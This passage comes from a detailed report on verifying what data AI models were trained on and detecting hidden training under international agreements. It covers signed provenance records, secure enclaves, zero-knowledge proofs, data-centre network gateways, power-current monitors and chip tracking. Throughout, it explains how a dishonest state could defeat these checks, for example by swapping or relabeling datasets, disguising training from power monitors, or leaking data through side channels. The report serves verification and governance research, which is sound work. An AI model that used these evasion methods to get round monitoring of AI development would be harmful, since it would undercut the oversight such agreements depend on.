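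That is modest evidence that the system could resist an intelligence service, which could spend months attacking it with full control of the computer. If the service obtained the signing keys, it could sign records of steps that never happened, and the certificate would still look valid. Liu and Sharma suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could replace the scrambled code, though they would require much more computation. As it stands, the system is better suited to researchers who want to trust each other's results than to rival armed forces.

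### Before and after the recorded run

Even a perfect record covers only the run it describes. To allow fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma let a run start from any weights the Verifier can examine. A Prover could train on the banned archive without keeping a record, then declare the resulting weights as the starting point for a second run and record that run accurately.

The seed that Choi and colleagues use prevents this when a model is trained from scratch, because the Verifier can compute what the random starting weights should be. For a fine-tuned model, the Prover would have to supply the records of every earlier run, back to the random start, and many existing models have no such records. Shavit proposes a similar rule to stop a Prover from presenting one long run as several unrelated short ones.

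The Prover could also keep training the model after the inspection. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests giving a hash of the approved weights to the company that runs the computers, which would refuse to run any others. If the developer owns the computers, the Verifier could send the model unusual prompts and compare its output probabilities with those of the approved version. Neither method would work well for a model on a classified military network, where no independent company runs the computers and the rival cannot send prompts. The Verifier also has no record to check if the Prover trains on computers it never declared.

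### Reworded text and approved lists

A true and complete record helps only if the Verifier can recognise the banned data in it. Exact hashes are poor at this because adding one comma to a file changes its hash. The rolling hash in Training Witnesses can still match the passages on either side of the comma. But a translation or thorough paraphrase leaves few long passages intact, and a program can reword a 5-million-token archive cheaply.

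A search for hashes can also leak secrets. Suppose a state gives inspectors the hashes of its launch manuals so that they can search a rival's training data for the manuals. If the rival has stolen some of them, it can hash its copies and learn which thefts the state is worried about. It can also test guesses about short passages. Adding random text to a file before hashing prevents such guesses, but other copies of the file then no longer match its hash, so the search fails.

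A treaty could instead list the data the Prover may use, rather than the data it may not. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposed this approach for commercial developers, who would train only on data from a public trust. The two states could agree on a set of approved datasets and exchange their hashes, and every batch in the training record would have to match the approved list. A paraphrased launch manual would fail this check even if the inspectors had never heard of it, because its hash would not be on the list.

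Exact hashes are most effective when a training run may use only files on an approved list, since a reworded file would not match any hash on it. This rule suits public data, such as protein sequences or web text, and a state could accept it for a civilian frontier model. It would be far more restrictive for a military model, because the state would have to submit every radar recording and maintenance log for approval. Someone would have to check that each file was harmless before adding its hash to the list, since the hash shows only that the file has not changed since its approval.

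### Data that does not exist before training

The method of Choi and colleagues does not fit reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of training leading models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and the training rewards those that scored well. Most of the data is the model's own attempts, produced during training, so the Prover cannot hash it beforehand or put it in a fixed random order.

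Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large batches, in which the Prover can hash each new batch and compute a fresh seed from the hash. This does not help when the attempts depend on weights that change after every step. Baker and colleagues add that the random order is only partly compatible with a curriculum, in which the developer deliberately orders the data, for example from easy to hard.

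Training Witnesses hashes each batch as it is used, so it does not need the data in advance. But its record does not show how the trainer produced that data. Suppose a scoring program has access to a rival's secret launch manual and rewards the model for answers that agree with it. After enough attempts, the model will have learned much of the manual. The recorded batches will contain only the model's own answers and their scores, and a replay of the updates will match the record.

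To find this, the Verifier would have to replay the attempts and the scoring as well as the updates. The Prover would need to keep the scoring program, the random numbers behind each attempt and a copy of any database or simulator the model used. A replay could then confirm that the declared scoring program gave the recorded scores, and inspectors could check what that program could access. If people did the scoring, nobody could replay it.

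### Checking secret records without reading them

Choi and colleagues assume that the Verifier is allowed to see the training data, weights and code and will keep them secret, but rival states cannot make that assumption.

Shavit suggests using a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the transcript itself into the cluster, where software confirms that the files match the hashes, replays parts of the run and searches the data for violations. Only the results leave the building. Scher and Thiergart also favour a data centre that both sides trust, and think partial replay there could verify practically every property of a training run, including its data.

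The cluster removes the need to trust a program on the Prover's machines, but it again requires stored checkpoints, which take up a lot of space. It also needs hardware similar enough to the Prover's to repeat the training within the allowed error. If a state trains on specialised chips that it does not sell, its rival would have to accept chips made by the state it is checking.

Both sides would have to supply secret data. To look for a stolen archive, the Verifier would load its own copy of the archive, and the Prover would load its military training data. With both texts, the software could search for paraphrases and translations as well as exact matches. It should report only whether the total amount of banned data exceeds an agreed limit. Even then, a state that could search repeatedly could submit one file at a time, with the limit set at zero, and work out exactly which of its files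 the rival had stolen and trained on. The two sides would therefore have to fix the size and number of searches before either loaded any data.

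## Signed datasets, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Companies that buy or share AI models also want to know what went into them, and engineers have built tools for this that don't require repeating the full training run. A developer can sign a record of where its data came from. A secure enclave can sign a statement about the files it processed. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else.

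Suppose two states have agreed not to train military models on intercepted calls involving each other's residents. One state's army wants a model to transcribe a dialect. It collects transcripts of public radio programmes, removes the duplicates, and fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining 400,000. The other state suspects that some of the transcripts come from intercepted calls.

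### A record of where the data came from

A provenance record gives a dataset's origin, its licence and every change made to it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for language models. The developer lists the datasets with their versions and hashes, the rule for sampling from them, the code, software libraries, settings and chip type, and the start and end times of the run. The developer then signs the list and ties it to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach the list to a different model.

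An automatic gate checks these records before a company uses a model or dataset from outside. It can allow the file, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. A treaty could adopt the quarantine rule, so that data without a complete record stayed out of training by default.

The scheme comes from a short position paper that reports no test results. It is designed to protect a company from tampered downloads, so the company using it has a reason to want the gate to work. Under a treaty, the army filling in the record would be the one under suspicion.

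The army's record might state that the army recorded 400,000 programmes from six public stations and removed duplicates with a particular piece of software. The head of its signals directorate might then sign the record. The signature shows that someone with the directorate's key vouched for these files and that nobody has changed them since. If an officer had mixed in 20,000 transcripts of intercepted calls before the signing, every check would still pass.

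Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit in programs that fetch data from the web. Such a program can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good reason to trust its data, though this helps little when the data comes from a rival's army.

A signature is more credible if it comes from someone with no reason to lie. For example, the radio stations could sign their own programmes as they broadcast them, and the rival could compare a few with its own recordings. Nobody outside the armed forces could do this for radar tracks or repair logs. Even a false record has some use, because it commits the army to a specific story that a defector or a leaked file could later disprove.

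The European Union's AI Act requires a much less detailed record. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Under the European Commission's template, the company names the main public datasets, lists the web domains that supplied the most material, and states whether it used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data. It gives amounts only in broad ranges and does not list individual files, so a small archive could easily go unmentioned. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so the army in the example would not have to publish anything.

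### How an enclave attests to training

A secure enclave can produce evidence about the training itself. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system for this from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both of which have protected modes that keep the computer's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. For the army's model, it would work as follows:

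1. The processor hashes the software that will run in the enclave, then starts it. The graphics chip supplies a statement about its own firmware and settings.
2. Someone requests a task, such as fine-tuning, and sends a fresh random number with the request so that the army cannot reuse old evidence.
3. The enclave hashes the starting model, the settings and the transcripts.
4. It fine-tunes the model and hashes the result.
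5. The processor puts these hashes and the random number into a report, and a separate protected program signs it.
6. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes it would expect to see.

Step 3 is harder than it looks. A large dataset does not fit in the enclave's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the army controls. The army could let the enclave hash a harmless file and then replace the file before training. To prevent this, the enclave hashes each record at the moment it reads it for training. Training usually reads records in random order, so the system combines their hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

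H(D) = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here h(dᵢ, i) is the hash of record i together with its position in the dataset, and q is a very large prime. Including the position prevents the army from passing off one record as another.

Intel and Nvidia supply the reference values for their chips and firmware. For datasets and models, Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on a "trusted authority", which rival states do not have. They could set up a joint body to keep a register of approved datasets. Without that register, the rival could not tell what data the hash of the army's 400,000 transcripts represents.

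The system can also link several steps, because the hash of one step's output should match the hash of the next step's input. One signed report could cover the removal of duplicates and another the fine-tuning. The two states could add a program that searches the transcripts for signs of a phone call and reports how many it found. The rival would then know that an agreed program had examined exactly the files that trained the model. This is much better evidence than an officer's signature, though a phone call rewritten as a radio interview might still go undetected.

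The measurements add little to training time. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2, the measurements took 0.014 per cent of the running time with the dataset in protected memory and 5.6 per cent with the dataset on disk. When they fine-tuned models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the measurements took at most 2.3 per cent. Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so hashing the army's transcripts once would add about 16 minutes.

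Quick tasks slow down proportionally more, because the hashing takes just as long. Computing statistics about a large collection of books from disk took 9.6 hours with the measurements and 5.5 hours without them. All of these comparisons were made on a computer already running in protected mode, so they exclude any overhead from that mode.

The experiments also used only one graphics chip, and the researchers leave training across many machines for later work. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, current enclaves are typically impractical for training the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Enclaves are much better suited to the army's fine-tuning run.

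### Who designed the chip, and who holds it?

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the chips work as their makers describe. They also leave out physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory, or swapping one graphics chip for another. These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud company that would lose its customers if they caught it cheating, but poor for an intelligence service that owns the building and can tamper with the hardware.

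Suppose the army is Chinese and uses the American chips in the experiment. An American Verifier might trust the design, but Chinese engineers could open the machine and spend years trying to extract its signing key. With the key, they could sign reports of training that never happened. The Chinese army, meanwhile, would worry about loading secret files into a chip that might contain an American back door.

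If the army is American, a Chinese Verifier has even less reason to trust the report, because the United States would control the building and could pressure the chip's maker. Using Chinese chips would only give the United States a similar reason to distrust the hardware.

*AViD Workshop 2026* recommends sealed cases that record any attempt to open them. These would help against physical attacks, but not against a flaw the designer had built in on purpose. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that a handful of companies own the relevant chip designs, and that an international agreement cannot rest on any one company's supply chain. They estimate that new chips made for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. An open design that both states could examine would take longer, because the states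 would first have to agree on it.

Another option is to leave the AI chips alone and put simpler devices around them, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

### What a zero-knowledge proof of training would show

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, because the rival can check it on its own computer. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, define a proof of training as one that shows a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about either. The army would prove a statement like this:

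> There is a set of 400,000 files with hash A. Running training program P on these files, from starting weights with hash B, produces a model with hash C.

The rival would receive the hashes and the proof, but no transcripts or weights. If the statement were false, the army would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that passed.

The difficulty is the cost of making the proof. The Prover has to express the calculation as a system of equations, called constraints, and do cryptographic work on all of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition on an AI chip. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ such operations:

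90 × 5.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 5 × 10¹³ constraints.

At the assumed speed, a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips would need about 14 hours to prove this one multiplication. A training step contains many hundreds of such multiplications, and a frontier training run can have a million steps or more. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one day of training would take the same computers almost 1,400 years.

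Rounding is another obstacle, because proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips constantly round their results. Earlier systems converted the model to whole numbers, so their proofs describe a slightly different calculation from that of an ordinary training run. A state therefore could not use them to prove how it had produced an existing model.

Researchers have reduced the computation these proofs require by proving less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proves a link between a model and a signed dataset without proving the training steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves every step, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains relatively few parameters. The table compares these with the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and three earlier systems they describe, ZKML, zkLLM and VeriLoRA.

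| System | What the proof covers | Parameters in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every step of LoRA fine-tuning | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
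| Namazi and colleagues | A link between weight changes and a signed dataset | 8 billion | 0.8 to 1.5 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Randomly chosen pretraining steps | 405 billion (estimate only) | About 7 hours per full step on 1,024 chips (calculated from their estimates) |

### Why the fastest proof shows the least

In Namazi and colleagues' system, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of the dataset. The developer calculates how much fine-tuning changed each weight and combines these changes with numbers derived from the signed description. The proof shows that the signature is genuine and that the developer did this arithmetic correctly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical questions and made the proofs on a laptop.

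All of these checks can pass even if the training didn't use the dataset. The army could get the radio transcripts signed, fine-tune the model on intercepted calls instead, and combine the resulting weight changes with the numbers from the radio dataset. The proof would pass because the signature would be genuine and the arithmetic correct. Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the signed data, but their security argument covers only forged signatures and false arithmetic, not this substitution. The argument also assumes that the authority is honest.

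The speed is less impressive given that the smallest proof contained only about 10,000 constraints. The paper also reports identical times for two tests, one that varies the number of layers in the model and one that varies the number of datasets, so at least one set of figures may be wrong.

### Proving every step of fine-tuning

Akgül and colleagues describe a system that would be much more useful to the rival. Before training, the developer hashes every example together with its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the program that cleaned it. For each training step, the developer proves that the examples came from this hashed set and that the update followed the declared method. The system combines these proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check.

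One pass through the army's transcripts would take 6,250 steps with the researchers' batches of 64 examples. At 17 to 31 seconds per step, the proofs would take between 29 and 54 hours, a delay that an army could easily accept. But the paper doesn't name the fine-tuned model or give its size, so the times may not apply to a model with 8 billion parameters. It also misattributes several well-known papers. Another group should reproduce the results before a government relies on them.

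The system can also enforce limits on categories of data. In one test, the researchers capped medical examples at 5 per cent of each pass through the dataset and proved that the training had stayed under the cap. A treaty could set the cap for intercepted calls at zero. However, the proof takes each example's category from its label, and the army writes the labels, so an intercepted call labelled "radio" would count as radio.

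### A design for frontier pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that earlier proofs require enormous amounts of computation because they cover the whole calculation. In their design, the developer trains the model normally and publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights, a private description of the training method, and selected intermediate results at every step. Separate devices record the traffic between the computers so that the developer cannot simply invent the results.

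An auditor then chooses a step and some random entries in its tables of numbers. The developer reruns the step from saved weights and proves that the chosen entries match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation. The proof reproduces the chip's rounding. This resembles replay, except that the auditor never sees the data, the weights or the model's design.

For a training run that costs $100 million, the developer would spend an estimated $2 million to $10 million extra, mostly on making the chips give exactly the same result each time. The developer would also have to store the weights, at 810 gigabytes per step, or be able to recreate them.

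The auditor would check 4,605 entries in most tables. If at least 1 per cent of the entries in a table were false, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 10²⁰. But if only one entry in 10,000 were false, the same check would find a false entry only 37 per cent of the time. Secretly adding a few pages of a launch manual to a batch of several million tokens could make about this share of the entries false, at least in the table where the text first enters the model.

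The auditor also has to choose the right step to check. By the paper's figures, proving one full step would take about 7,200 chip-hours, while the whole training run takes about 10 million. Proving 1 per cent of a million steps would therefore take about seven times as much computing as the training. The design suits limits on computing power, which it can check by counting, and this is the first use the paper proposes. It is poorly suited to finding a small archive in the training data, because even replaying 1 per cent of the steps would probably miss it.

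Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version about 36 months after their June 2026 paper, and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each weight, which nobody has done for a full language model in the chip's own arithmetic. They propose testing this first on a model with only a million parameters, and say a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign.

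The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many leading models do. Chips make occasional random errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a cheating developer could try to pass off a false step as one of them.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running parts of the work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B". Re-running seems the better choice for any agreement in the next few years.

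Proving a single property of the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how to prove how well a secret model predicts a given text, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for such a proof does not depend on the number of training steps. A rival could use this proof for membership inference without seeing the model's weights. But the text has to be public, so the rival would have to reveal the manual it was worried about, and the result would be no more reliable than any other membership test.

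### After a perfect proof

Even if all these problems were solved and the army proved that its model came from the 400,000 committed files, the rival wouldn't know whether the files are radio programmes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues offer a partial answer. Before training, the developer would commit to a claim about its data, for example that an agreed classifier would flag less than 1 per cent of it. To prove the claim, the developer would run the classifier on a random sample of the committed files. For a dataset as small as the army's, the proof might cover every file. But the classifier is public, so the army could run it privately and rewrite each intercepted call until it passed.

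Like a replayed record, the proof also doesn't cover any training before or after the run. If the army began with an openly released model, the rival could confirm this from the hash but would still have to rely on the original developer's account of the pretraining.

Enclaves help somewhat against later training. The system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues can attest which model produced a given answer, and attestation took up 4 to 11 per cent of the running time in conversations of 50 questions. The rival could therefore confirm that the approved model was answering during a demonstration, but not that the army used the same model afterwards, because the army decides which answers to attest.

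## Recording what enters a data centre and finding hidden training

A secure enclave reports only on the work that its owner runs inside it. A recorder on a data centre's network cables would capture all the traffic on them, including traffic from work the owner never declared. Cankaya and colleagues have designed such a recorder, called the Secure Gateway Device. It would hash all data entering or leaving the site, so that the owner could not easily misrepresent it later.

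The gateway would help a Verifier check whether declared records are true and whether declared computers did anything else. It would not show whether the data was permitted or reveal a secret data centre. To find one, a rival would need other evidence, such as electricity readings, chip sales records and satellite images.

### How the gateway works

Data usually reaches a data centre in encrypted form, and a computer at the edge of the site decrypts it. The gateway would sit just behind that computer, before the internal network carries the data to individual machines. It would handle traffic in both directions as follows:

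1. It overwrites any part of a packet (a small unit of network traffic) that the sender could choose freely and use for a hidden message, such as a connection number.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them at a fixed rate, so that their timing cannot carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents of each packet or group of packets.
4. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre.

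The Prover keeps a full copy of the data for as long as the agreement requires.

Neither state has to trust the other's processors. The Prover mainly worries that the hashing chip could smuggle secrets to the Verifier. A passive splitter, which diverts some of the light in a fibre without any electronics, gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives. The Prover can compute the hashes from its own records and check that they match this copy. It also runs a separate stage that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the Verifier uses another splitter to check that this stage has not changed the hashes.

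Some of the overwriting needs random numbers, and a state that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random.

Hashes can still reveal very short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

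### Challenging a record

The Verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The Prover sends the data to a separate checking facility, where software re-runs the declared work and tests whether it produces the same traffic and hash. The Verifier learns whether the record was true without seeing the data. If the Prover had secretly replaced the declared model with a version trained on a banned archive, the re-run would probably give different answers and expose the swap.

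If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, by the same sampling formula as for replayed training steps. A busier data centre would not need more challenges.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed in a deliberately wasteful case, in which 100,000 Nvidia chips each send users 2,000 tokens a second, with each token in its own packet. A year of hashes would fill 200 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the Prover's copy of the outgoing data would fill 1,260 petabytes. Disks for that copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Packing more tokens into each packet could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude. Developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and the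 parts would cost less.

For a data ban, though, 0.1 per cent is a lot. In this example it is more than six trillion packets a year, and a secret archive of 5 million tokens, or about 20 megabytes of text, would fit into roughly 14,000 packets. Random challenges would almost certainly miss an archive that small.

The Verifier would do better to check all the incoming data, which matters most for a data ban and, in this example, takes up far less space than the outgoing answers. The checking facility could search all of it for banned files, though reworded files might still get through.

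### Data that never crosses the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but have not built one. Their design also assumes that someone physically monitors the site, since an officer could otherwise bypass the gateway by carrying in a launch manual on a memory stick. The gateway would also miss any data stored on the site's disks before the gateway was installed. A treaty would need a separate rule for that data. For example, it could require inspectors to supervise the hashing of every disk on the first day and log all storage equipment that enters afterwards.

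*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes guarding such a site with a mix of cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, security staff and unannounced hardware inspections. The plan would allow a hidden leak of a few kilobits per second, because blocking every leak would be much more expensive. It is based on three weeks of research, and no one has tested it on a real site.

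That tolerance makes sense for protecting a model but not for enforcing a ban on a small archive. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 50 years. If data could leak in at the same rate, a 20-megabyte archive could enter in nine hours. A collection of 100 billion words, like the one reported at Unit 8200, would take at least 30 years.

The model's answers are another weak point because they can vary slightly between runs, and a re-run would not expose messages hidden in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations more exactly repeatable would reduce the leak.

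### Detecting training from a chip's electric current

A Verifier could also watch for undeclared training by measuring the current supplied to the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours.

Kimpson fitted a program only to permitted work: an idle chip, a model processing prompts and a model generating answers. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson's program splits the recording into five-second windows and flags those that don't resemble the permitted work. It raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

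The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal use, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1 per cent of those in which the chip was idle.

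These errors led to one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 16 chips would produce about 44 false alarms a day, and 100,000 chips more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could not investigate that many. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a large cluster.

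A dishonest operator could undermine the method by training a model while inspectors recorded the supposedly permitted work. The monitor would then treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. If the owner has declared some training, the current does not show which data that training used, so fine-tuning on radio transcripts would look much the same as fine-tuning on intercepted calls. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to checking only totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training. The sensor would be most useful at sites where a treaty allowed only the use of finished models, because any training there would be a violation.

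In an earlier experiment, described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The hardest case was LoRA fine-tuning mixed in with ordinary use. Their classifier detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time when it had no examples of that disguise. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when training updates the model raised this to at least 98 per cent. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning takes little equipment, since all 17 models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ran on one chip.

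### One meter for a whole building

Fitting and guarding a sensor on every chip in a large data centre would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single power meter for the building could be enough to detect training. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same pace.

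In simulations, their program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

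However, the program looks for one dominant training run, which accounts for 90 per cent of the peak power used for AI work in the simulations. It treats small training and fine-tuning runs as part of the permitted background. That is reasonable for a limit on computing power, but a small run could violate a data ban.

Measuring total energy leaves a similar gap. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading could rule out. In the worst case, the reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. This can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. When the Verifier could also re-run the declared work under the strictest conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with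 10,000 chips, that would still equal the work of 590 chips running full-time.

### Counting chips and searching for buildings

Sensors cannot help at a site that the Verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new AI chips well, because very few factories can make them. A register could record each chip's movements from the factory to a monitored site. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 control methods, Ansari (2026) also considers location checks feasible in the near term. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was.

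Chips already sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, then compare them with owners' inventories. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but to leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

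Inspectors can visit suspicious buildings, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use now. But it takes many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres against their building plans to rule out hidden rooms, and using cameras to show that nobody has moved or tampered with the chips.

Inspectors can use satellite images to find large sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, though infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays nearly constant all day. Smaller sites are much harder to find. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with figures for two other sites. The figures for one of the largest known data centres come from the research group Epoch AI, and those for a very small site come from Parshall (2026),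 *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Approximate power | What could reveal the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2 in Memphis) | 946 megawatts | Its size alone |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Very little, as it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
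| 16 | 26 kilowatts, including cooling | Constant power use equal to that of about 20 American households |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. But they could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

### A two-year run and a six-minute run

Parshall looks for smaller sites in electricity records. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to about 16 H100s unregistered. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but hardly any use it at a constant rate day and night, as a training site would. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, searched its network for illegal cannabis farms, each of which used about as much power as 16 AI chips, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 per cent.

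A small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

But these estimates assume the chips run for months. The table compares Parshall's example of a very large pretraining run with the earlier example of fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model in six minutes.

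| | Large pretraining run | Fine-tuning on a small archive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| H100 chips | About 20,000 | 16 |
| Time | 2 years | 6 minutes |
| Power | 32 megawatts | 26 kilowatts |
| Electricity | 560 million kilowatt-hours | 2.6 kilowatt-hours |

The pretraining run needs a site large enough to spot by satellite, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise it. The fine-tuning run uses about as much electricity as an average American household uses in two hours. A hundred passes through the archive would take only ten hours. A smaller model might need just one chip, and Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable.

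Methods built to enforce computing limits would therefore probably miss a state that fine-tuned a model on a rival's launch manuals. They would be better at detecting training on bulk personal data, because the nine-week run on 100 billion words would last long enough for its constant power use to show up in electricity records.

The rival would still need access to those records. Parshall is mainly concerned with private groups that hide training from their own government, which can get data from electricity companies. A government that broke a treaty could withhold or falsify the data. It could also fine-tune the model at a known military site, where a few more kilowatts would attract no attention.

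The best evidence might therefore come from people. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and suggests offering whistleblowers financial rewards, and asylum for them and their families. Much of what is known about Unit 8200's language model came from insiders, as it seems did much of what is known about GoLaxy. But fine-tuning on a small archive might involve only a handful of officers, all with security clearances and a lot to lose by talking.

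## What arms inspections show about checking secret data

Power meters and whistleblowers can reveal that a rival trained a model in secret. But to find out whether the model was trained on stolen secrets, a state has to say what the secrets are and the rival has to show its training data, and neither will want to disclose first.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1980s, because they had to check weapons whose designs the owner would never show them. Negotiators therefore looked for measurements that would let inspectors answer one agreed question and learn little else.

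### Neutrons from a missile canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had a longer range and the same first stage. American negotiators feared that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 might hide an SS-20. They could distinguish the two missiles by their nuclear warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one.

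According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union agreed after considerable discussion to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from a canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one, and the inspectors compared their readings with benchmarks from a special inspection in summer 1989. The readings revealed little about how the Soviet Union built its warheads. Dupree's *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that no other verification measure in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

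The treaty also let about 30 American inspectors live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watch what left its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Neither group could enter the plant it watched.

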